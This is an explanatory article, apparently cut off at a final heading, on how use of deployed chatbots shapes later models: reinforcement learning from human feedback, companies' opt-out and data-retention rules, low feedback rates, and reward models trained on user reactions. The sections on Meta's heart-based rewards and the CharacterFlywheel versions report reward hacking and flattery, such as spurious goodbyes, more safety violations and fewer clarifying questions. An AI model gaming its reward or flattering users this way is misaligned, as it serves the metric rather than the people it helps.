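# How the use of deployed AI models shapes what the next models can do

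## How use of one model can shape the next

Developers release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in series. For example, GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed Claude Opus 5. A *model generation* is one released version in such a series, which the developer trained after its predecessor was already in use. While people use one generation, they ask it questions, complain about its answers, copy the good ones into their own work and decide whether the product is worth paying for. Some of this activity can change what the next generation is good at, whether or not anyone planned it.

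### How developers make a model

Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides training into two broad steps. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into short chunks called tokens, and learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model has learned grammar and many facts, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant.

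Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, which is more next-token training on examples of requests followed by good responses. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. People cannot score millions of responses, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward.

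OpenAI's InstructGPT, a reworking of its base model GPT-3, is the historical starting point for doing this with customers' requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe each step. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses for a supervised set of about 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The reward model $r_\theta$ learned from those rankings by minimising

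$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred out of a pair and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2 the higher-scoring response has about an 88% chance.

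Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Leaving aside an extra term that mixes some pretraining back in, the quantity to maximise was

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the supervised model gave it at the start. The part after the minus sign is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it used to be, the penalty is 2.3 times $\beta$; if nothing has changed, it is zero. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which matters because a reward model is only an estimate of human judgement.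 Push hard enough on an estimate and the training finds responses that score well and that no person would want, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

The responses in this last stage are *on-policy data*, meaning that the version of the model being trained generated them. Last year's chat logs are not on-policy for this year's model, because an older model generated the responses. The prompts in those logs are still useful, because a developer can give them to the new model and get new responses, which is how OpenAI used its 31,000 prompts.

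Later practice follows the same outline but adds more signals and checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT through reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, so one can picture the total as a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, in which adding a new signal dilutes the others. The candidate model then goes through fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on trials by staff, and safety evaluations. Next, the company runs an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two model versions and compares what they do. If the results look good, the company releases the model. Developers rarely do all this just once; *Deep Reinforcement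 Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes them repeatedly revising the preference data, test prompts and reward models.

### What InstructGPT's customers asked for

All of those 31,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using an earlier InstructGPT. A recurring notice warned them that OpenAI could train on their data. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user. At first, customers did not often give GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors wrote the first batch of prompts, basing some on the uses that people had described when applying for access. Customers supplied instructions in quantity only after a model that followed instructions was in service, and OpenAI then trained the next model on those instructions.

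Contractors sorted the customers' prompts in the reward-model dataset by type:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generation (write a story, an advert, a letter) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

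Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of this, while classification and question answering make up about 18%. Academic datasets of the time contained more classification and question answering than generation and brainstorming, because a program can grade a classification but can't easily grade a story. More than 96% of the training data as a whole was in English.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of academic tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. InstructGPT had an advantage because it was also trained with reinforcement learning. Against the version with only supervised fine-tuning, a fairer comparison, the FLAN model still won just 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Even this test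 favored InstructGPT, because the prompts came from the same Playground as its training prompts, though from new customers. Contractors had also written its examples with care, so the results don't separate the effect of the mix of requests from that of the quality of the answers.

Training on customers' tasks also made the model worse at some things customers seldom asked for, including certain reading-comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this an "alignment tax", and the company reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Customers contributed the questions, and contractors judged the model's answers.

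### Four routes from use to the next model

Suppose a shopkeeper uploads a spreadsheet with a wrong yearly total and asks a chatbot to fix it. The chatbot corrects a sum that stops three rows short but misses a second error, which it fixes after the shopkeeper points it out.

The conversation itself may become training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of unreleased models. A developer could keep only the shopkeeper's request, as with InstructGPT, and have the new model attempt the repair. It could also use the whole exchange, including the correction, as a worked example, or pay people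 to grade the replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. It also reserves the right to reuse the material to train newer versions.

Developers can use people's reactions to a model as rewards in training. A thumbs-up from the shopkeeper would be *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose. The message about the second fault is *implicit feedback*, from which a developer can infer that the first reply fell short. OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it reversed within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Reactions can also affect which model is released, even when no model is trained on them. OpenAI looks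 at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in the A/B tests that help it decide which candidate to release.

Model outputs can also reach later training data through the public web. The shopkeeper might post the repaired formula on a forum, and is more likely to do so if it works. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue that users thereby filter what later web scrapes collect. In a simulation of this loop, a small model more than doubled its score on planning puzzles. Such filtering is called *curation*, the choice of which model outputs to keep, share or train on. Web crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran to about May 2026, by which time forums had long been full of chatbot output. Any company can crawl a public page, so a repair by ChatGPT may end up in the training data for Claude. Companies also curate outputs themselves,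 as OpenAI did when it generated synthetic training data for Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

Customer demand can shape the next model even if the shopkeeper's chat is never used in training. A company that believes customers want working spreadsheets can commission expert examples and write new tests. It can also build *RL environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a broken workbook plus a program that recalculates it and checks the totals. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, described a project named Mercury in which more than 100 former investment bankers earned 150 dollars an hour for writing prompts and building financial models in Excel. Contractors were to submit one financial model a week and fix any faults a reviewer found before the work went into OpenAI's systems. A year later, OpenAI advertised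 "targeted training for professional environments" and polished spreadsheets in its launch text for Astra, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic (2026) also lists spreadsheets among the strengths of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### When a difference counts as steering

Those spreadsheets may not be a result of how people used ChatGPT. Investment banks pay a lot for junior analysts' time, so OpenAI might have hired the bankers anyway. *Steering by usage* therefore means a difference in what the next model is good at that would not exist if people had used the previous model differently, with compute held equal.

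Let $s(u,c)$ be the next model's *capability profile*, its scores across a list of skills, given a history of use $u$ and an amount of compute $c$. Steering is the difference $s(u,c) - s(u',c)$, where $u'$ is a different history of use. Compute has to stay fixed because a popular model earns money that buys more chips, and more chips tend to improve most skills at once. If compute could vary, every commercial success would look like steering.

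Under this definition, Mercury counts only if the money would have gone elsewhere had people used the model differently. The shopkeeper's conversation can enter the training data without shaping the next model, if thousands like it are already there or if the bankers' workbooks would have taught the same repair.

Nobody can observe what the next model would have been like if people had used the current one differently. An A/B test does not show this, because it varies the model, while the definition concerns what happens when the use varies. Experiments that train one base model in two ways come closer. *Vela* (2026) trained a Qwen model on 18,800 examples built on user behaviour, then put it and the original through reinforcement learning with the same settings. The model trained on the behavioural data scored 66.2 on the project's own benchmark, and the original scored 58.5. So the effect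 of such data can persist through later training. But the first model also had more training in total, and the experiment compares having the data with not having it, rather than comparing two patterns of use.

### New skills, and better use of old ones

If the next chatbot repairs the workbook better, it may only have changed in style, making the same repair but explaining it more neatly. It may instead have become more reliable, succeeding every time at a repair its predecessor managed one time in four. It has gained a new skill only if it can make a repair that its predecessor would have missed in any number of attempts.

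In 2022 OpenAI thought that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Researchers can check such a claim by giving the original model repeated attempts at a problem. They usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies this measure to 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after. The original model's pass@k on them was 0.235 for one attempt, 0.78 for eight and 1.00 for 64, so it could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting just the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring the model close to the version trained with reinforcement learning.

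This is thin evidence about the largest models, and longer training may do more. In the study of the 29 problems, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 0.300 to 0.408 when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. The researchers conclude that sustained training can add modest reasoning ability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning makes it do so more often. If it can perform each part but never the whole, the obstacle is combining the parts. If it lacks some of the parts, it has to acquire them.

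A thumbs-up can make a spreadsheet repair more frequent only if the model already produces that repair occasionally. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training on rewards for final answers may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model. If the model cannot follow a reference from one sheet to another, it will not produce a good repair for the shopkeeper to reward. Someone has to supply the missing step, whether a user who types it into the chat, a stranger on a forum or a former banker paid 150 dollars an hour.

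## Which users and conversations reach the training data

A conversation can help train a later model only if the developer has permission to use it, still has a copy, and selects it from millions of others. Permission depends mostly on the type of account. Developers can generally train on conversations from personal plans unless the user objects, but they generally need the customer's agreement to train on those from business plans. As a result, the logs available for training leave out much of what companies do with AI.

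### Account types and settings

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats from personal Claude accounts (Free, Pro and Max) if the user allows it. This permission covers the whole conversation, as well as coding sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It does not cover raw files that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, but it does cover anything the user copies from those files into the chat. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training.

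Anthropic loosened its rule on which chats it could use for training in autumn 2025. Before the change, it trained only on chats from people who had switched the setting on; afterwards, it could train on chats from anyone who had not switched it off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage in AI model training*. Anthropic presents this as a choice, and under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, anyone who wanted to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025 had to make a selection. This differs somewhat from a default that people never see, though how many agreed probably depended on how the screen presented the choice.

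For business products, by contrast, the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training on customers' data unless they send feedback or otherwise agree. Anthropic's *Data usage* applies the same rule to Claude Code under Team and Enterprise plans and through the API, the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software. If two programmers do the same work in Claude Code, one with a personal subscription and the other on a Team plan, only the first one's work might be used to train the next model.

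OpenAI divides users in about the same way. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. Switching it off keeps new conversations out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI can train on the wider project environment in Codex. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business, education and healthcare workspaces or from the API. OpenAI says API customers can volunteer their data, including the tests they use to evaluate models. Those tests could be more informative than ordinary logs because they show what a customer counts as success.

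Google's main control is a setting called Keep Activity. While it is on, the company can use chats with Gemini to train its models, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. This includes transcripts of spoken conversations but, by default, not the recordings. For programmers, payment also matters, because Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let the company use what people submit to the free version of the API to develop its products.

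Meta continually adds new training data, including people's interactions with its AI features. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported in November 2024 that only users in Europe and Brazil could opt out, though Meta promised not to train on deleted chats. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that questions put to Meta AI in the EU would also be used for training, partly to teach its models about European languages and cultures. Facebook's December 2025 policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), so a person who never opens the chatbot can still appear in its logs.

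xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, lets people who log in to its chatbot Grok opt out. In some regions outside the EU and UK, people who use it without logging in have no such option, according to the terms that xAI (2025) published.

The most recent big change came on April 24, 2026, when GitHub began training the models behind its coding assistant, Copilot, on data from individual subscribers who don't opt out. It had built its first models from public data and hand-written samples, then added data on how Microsoft employees used the tool. GitHub says the employee data raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions in several programming languages, but gives no figures. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises not to train on the stored contents of private code repositories, but if a programmer asks Copilot about a private file, GitHub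 can use the question and the code sent with it. It may share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers for their own training.

| Company | Personal use that can train models | Ways to keep a chat out | What a rating can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | Setting, or incognito chat | The whole conversation |
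| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, by default | Setting, or temporary chat | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Google | Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on | Setting, or temporary chat | The last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Meta (2024 terms) | Conversations with Meta AI | Deletion; opt-out in Europe and Brazil | No separate rule |
| xAI (2025 terms) | Grok chats | Setting, or private chat | The feedback, even after an opt-out |
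| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, by default | Setting | No separate rule |

The last column matters because a thumbs-down can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If the shopkeeper has switched off training in ChatGPT but then gives one answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Ratings can therefore come from people whose unrated chats can't be used for training, including some business users, but only from those who choose to rate answers.

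### Storage, safety review and the removal of personal details

A developer can train on a chat only while it has a copy. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The five-year period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so a user could make last year's conversation available for training by adding one more question. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and keeps chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off. If human reviewers have read a chat, however, Google detaches it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

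Developers can reuse old prompts, so one person's requests may affect several generations of models if they are stored for a long time. But developers don't always train on the data they store. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun keeping data from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, despite agreements with some companies not to keep any. Anthropic said the reason was safety work.

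The same article describes how a company can lose a large amount of usage data at once. In one test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, then promised to delete all the user data already uploaded. If the company kept that promise, it cannot train future models on any of that data, even the data from users who were happy to share it.

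Anthropic and OpenAI can train on some conversations for safety purposes even when users have opted out. Anthropic can use chats flagged by its systems to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI may train on sessions from Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved users more access for sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks. Developers may therefore have a more complete record of suspicious requests than of ordinary ones, because users can withhold the ordinary ones from training.

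The companies then clean the remaining data. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive information, and GitHub uses filters and strips out identifying details where it can. OpenAI tries to reduce the amount of personal information, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality material. This cleaning should do little harm to the shopkeeper's example, because the repair works just as well without customers' names. It could do more harm to conversations about someone's illness or family, where personal details often make one answer better than another, but the companies give no measurements of this harm.

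Developers don't have to use every conversation available to them. Google sends only a subset of chats to human reviewers, who judge the answers and suggest better ones for Gemini to learn from. OpenAI capped the number of prompts it used from each customer for InstructGPT, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the data. Choices like these can affect what reaches the training data as much as privacy settings do, and outsiders can seldom see them.

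### What people ask for, and what is missing from the logs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the mix of requests. The study used automated classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million conversations, sampled between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages, while writing and seeking information made up about 24% each. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and about 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

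Those figures come from personal accounts, and the researchers left out anyone who had opted out of training. The study therefore reflects what OpenAI could train on more closely than it reflects everything people do with its models. Its low share of coding conversations understates how much people use the models for code, because many programmers work through the API or in dedicated coding tools, which the sample did not include.

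The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory, Tamkin et al., 2025) compared a million conversations on Claude.ai, which Anthropic could train on by default, with a million exchanges through the API, which it could not. Computing and mathematical tasks, most of them programming, made up 36% of the Claude.ai conversations and 44% of the API exchanges. If total use were split equally between the two, an assumption made only for illustration, such tasks would be 40% of all use but 36% of the part that Anthropic could train on by default.

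The larger difference between API customers and Claude.ai users was in how they worked. Customers handed over the task more or less completely in 77% of API exchanges, compared with about half of Claude.ai conversations. Training on consumer chats alone would therefore give a model many examples of people correcting it as they go, and fewer of a business giving it a job and waiting for the result. These figures predate the models now on sale, and the shift towards agents that work alone for hours may have changed them considerably. Opt-outs could change the mix of training data further if people with confidential work are more likely to switch training off.

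Nobody outside the companies can accurately calculate the mix of user conversations available for training. EU rules require developers to disclose whether they trained a model on user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The public summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 disclose this. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab lists models that it thinks need such a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero for disclosure of its largest sources of usage data. Even a complete list of sources would not show what share of the data came from each kind of task, such as spreadsheet repair or homework.

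### Why few people give feedback

In most conversations, the user never says whether the answer was good. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset built by searching 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations for users' written reactions to the answers. The search found reactions in 38,992 conversations, a little under 4%. Many were comments like "wrong", from which a developer can learn that something failed but not what.

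Sharma and her colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out why. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and the other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience with complex tasks. When a chatbot went wrong, people most often repeated or rephrased the request. Some started a new chat or tried a different company's model. Others took an imperfect answer and fixed it themselves because that was quicker. The inexperienced users often gave up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

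The researchers group the obstacles into four barriers. The first is *common ground*, where the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user stops trying to bring it back. The second is *verifiability*, the effort of checking whether an answer is true. The third is *communication*, the difficulty of explaining what is wrong. One interviewee, for example, struggled to describe where parts of a chart should go. The fourth is *informativeness*, because people usually say too little for the model to work with.

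The sixteen interviews suggest which failures will be missing from the data, though they are too few to show how common each barrier is. If the shopkeeper gives up and corrects the total by hand, the log may look the same as that of a satisfied user who got an answer and left. People who are short of time may also copy an answer without checking it, so they can miss a made-up reference but still give a clumsy sentence a thumbs-down. Feedback will therefore probably reveal obvious faults more reliably than faults that take an expert an hour to find.

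The design of feedback forms partly explains why users don't give feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 32 AI products ask for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several features of eBay, which took part in the research. The forms were often hard to find, used unclear terms, and were designed with little attention to what users would gain from filling them in. Users have another reason not to give feedback, because under the terms of service a single click can release a whole conversation.

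Better feedback forms seem to help. Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot with six aids for giving feedback and asked 20 people to use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids. The study was small and participants knew they were taking part in research, so it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's ordinary users would start to comment.

### How a small task can supply a fifth of the feedback

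Privacy rules and rating habits can together greatly distort the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models handle a million conversations, 50,000 of them about planning meals. Almost all meal planners have personal accounts, so the company may train on 95% of their conversations. The other 950,000 conversations include a lot of business use, and the company may train on only 40% of them. Meal planners rate 2% of their trainable conversations, and everyone else rates 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody rates a conversation that is otherwise off limits. The company then gets 950 rated conversations about meal planning and 3,800 about everything else, so meal planning makes up 5% of all conversations but 20% of the rated ones.

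| Stage (invented numbers) | Meal planning | Everything else | Meal planning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |
| Conversations available for training | 47,500 | 380,000 | 11% |
| Conversations with a rating | 950 | 3,800 | 20% |

In general, if task $i$ makes up a share $u_i$ of all use, the company may train on a fraction $e_i$ of it, and users rate a fraction $c_i$ of that, then the task's share of the feedback is

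$$f_i = \frac{u_i\, e_i\, c_i}{\sum_j u_j\, e_j\, c_j}$$

Meal-planning conversations are 2.4 times as likely as others to be available for training, and their users give ratings twice as often. These modest differences multiply, so a meal-planning conversation is nearly five times as likely to produce a rating that can be used for training.

If the company trains a reward model on these ratings and counts each one equally, a fifth of the ratings it learns from will be about meals. The reward model may get very good at telling a helpful recipe from an unhelpful one but remain fairly poor at judging answers about contracts. The next chatbot won't necessarily be four times better at recipes than it would have been, because extra ratings on the same subject tend to add less and less, and the company has other sources of training data.

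The company could also correct for the imbalance by weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample, a standard method in survey research. A meal-planning conversation has a 1.9% chance of producing a rating ($0.95 \times 0.02$), so each rating would stand for about 53 conversations. Any other conversation has a 0.4% chance, so each of those ratings would stand for 250. With these weights, meal planning goes back to 5% of the total.

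The weights correct the balance between tasks, but they don't correct for some people within a task being more likely than others to give ratings. If the accountants who rate answers are mostly those who have just received a bad one, counting each of them 250 times won't show what satisfied accountants thought. Weighting also can't help when a task is done only on business accounts that share no data and send no ratings. A company that wants its next model to be good at such a task has to get examples another way, such as by hiring people who used to do the job.

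## How ratings and reactions are turned into training rewards

A thumbs-up applies to one answer from an older model, so it can't directly score the new answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore train a reward model on past reactions to predict how users would react to new answers. Two teams at Meta have published detailed accounts of doing this with products in daily use, and they reached different conclusions about how strongly to optimize a model for the predicted reactions.

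### Predicting which replies will get a heart

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. If the share of replies that a user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, after controlling for factors such as the number of messages sent. The same difference in the share given a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

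Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. At the ordinary rate, it would take about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply and a label $s$, which was 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 then learned to output a probability $p$ of a heart by minimising

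$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The loss is small when the model predicts a high probability of a heart for replies that received one and a low probability for replies that didn't. Adding so many hearts makes the predicted probabilities too high, but this does little harm because training mostly depends on which of several replies is most likely to get a heart.

InstructGPT's contractors compared several answers to the same prompt, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

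The heart model also predicted the results of real A/B tests. The team scored ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in the A/B tests. A company could therefore use such a model before release to spot a version that users will like less. Training a chatbot on these scores is a harder test of the heart model because of the risk of reward hacking.

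### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, which differed only in how much the heart score counted. All three also used a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both learned from paid annotators' judgements. For each prompt, each version wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored best, under a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. The team tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

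| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

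The heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped very little, so it relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores. That didn't fully work, since both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules more often than the version trained without them.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length stayed about the same. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were also the main sources of hearts in the training data. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. A model trained on hearts might give the shopkeeper with the wrong yearly total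 a warmer reply, but there's no reason to expect a more accurate one.

The version with the highest heart weight also learned to hack its reward. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model started to use phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when nobody was leaving, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the scores, but they didn't test this.

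### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

The second team worked on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. The team made seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by March 2025. After each release, it collected new conversations, updated its reward models and trained the next version.

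To keep the busiest parts of the product from dominating what the model learned, the team removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the conversations and made sure that at least 10% of the samples were opening turns. It first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward, but role-play and romance came up four times too often because long conversations got lower scores whatever their quality. So it switched to prompts on which the model's own replies varied most in score.

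Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who read conversations and chose the more engaging of two replies. Users' reactions were noisier, so the team treated them as a secondary source. It tried five: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only in *rejection sampling*, where a model writes several replies to a real prompt, the reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a supervised training example if its score is high enough.

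Nie and colleagues decided against using these reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs learns to write a long answer instead of asking.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where replies are full of thanks and flattery, a bias that the researchers connect to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.
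- Some activities get far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can do well by recognising a romantic role-play without judging the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can affect the prediction more than the latest reply does.

Rejection sampling doesn't remove these biases, but it probably limits the harm, because it only chooses among replies the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, as it did with "bye".

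### How version 12 failed

The team compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. *Breadth* is based on how regularly people in each group used the product during the week, and *depth* on how much they used it if they used it at all. The team also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which its reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. It did this separately for prompts from the public and prompts from internal testers.

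| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
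| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat their baseline, which is true of breadth and depth separately. Only six improved on both, because version 8 fell on breadth and version 12 fell on depth. Some of the gains also had little to do with feedback. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and when that feature was tested alone, it raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did.

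Version 12 looked like the best version yet on public prompts, with a win rate of 70.7% according to the reward model. But its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7%, and real users then spent less time with it. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, and adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. However, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public prompts and was one of the most successful versions. A large gap between the win rates on public and internal prompts may be a better warning sign than a high win rate, although one failure is little evidence for a rule.

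A more accurate reward model wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that adding more couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because earlier messages in the training conversations contained emojis and the model copied their style.

### Why recent conversations are worth more

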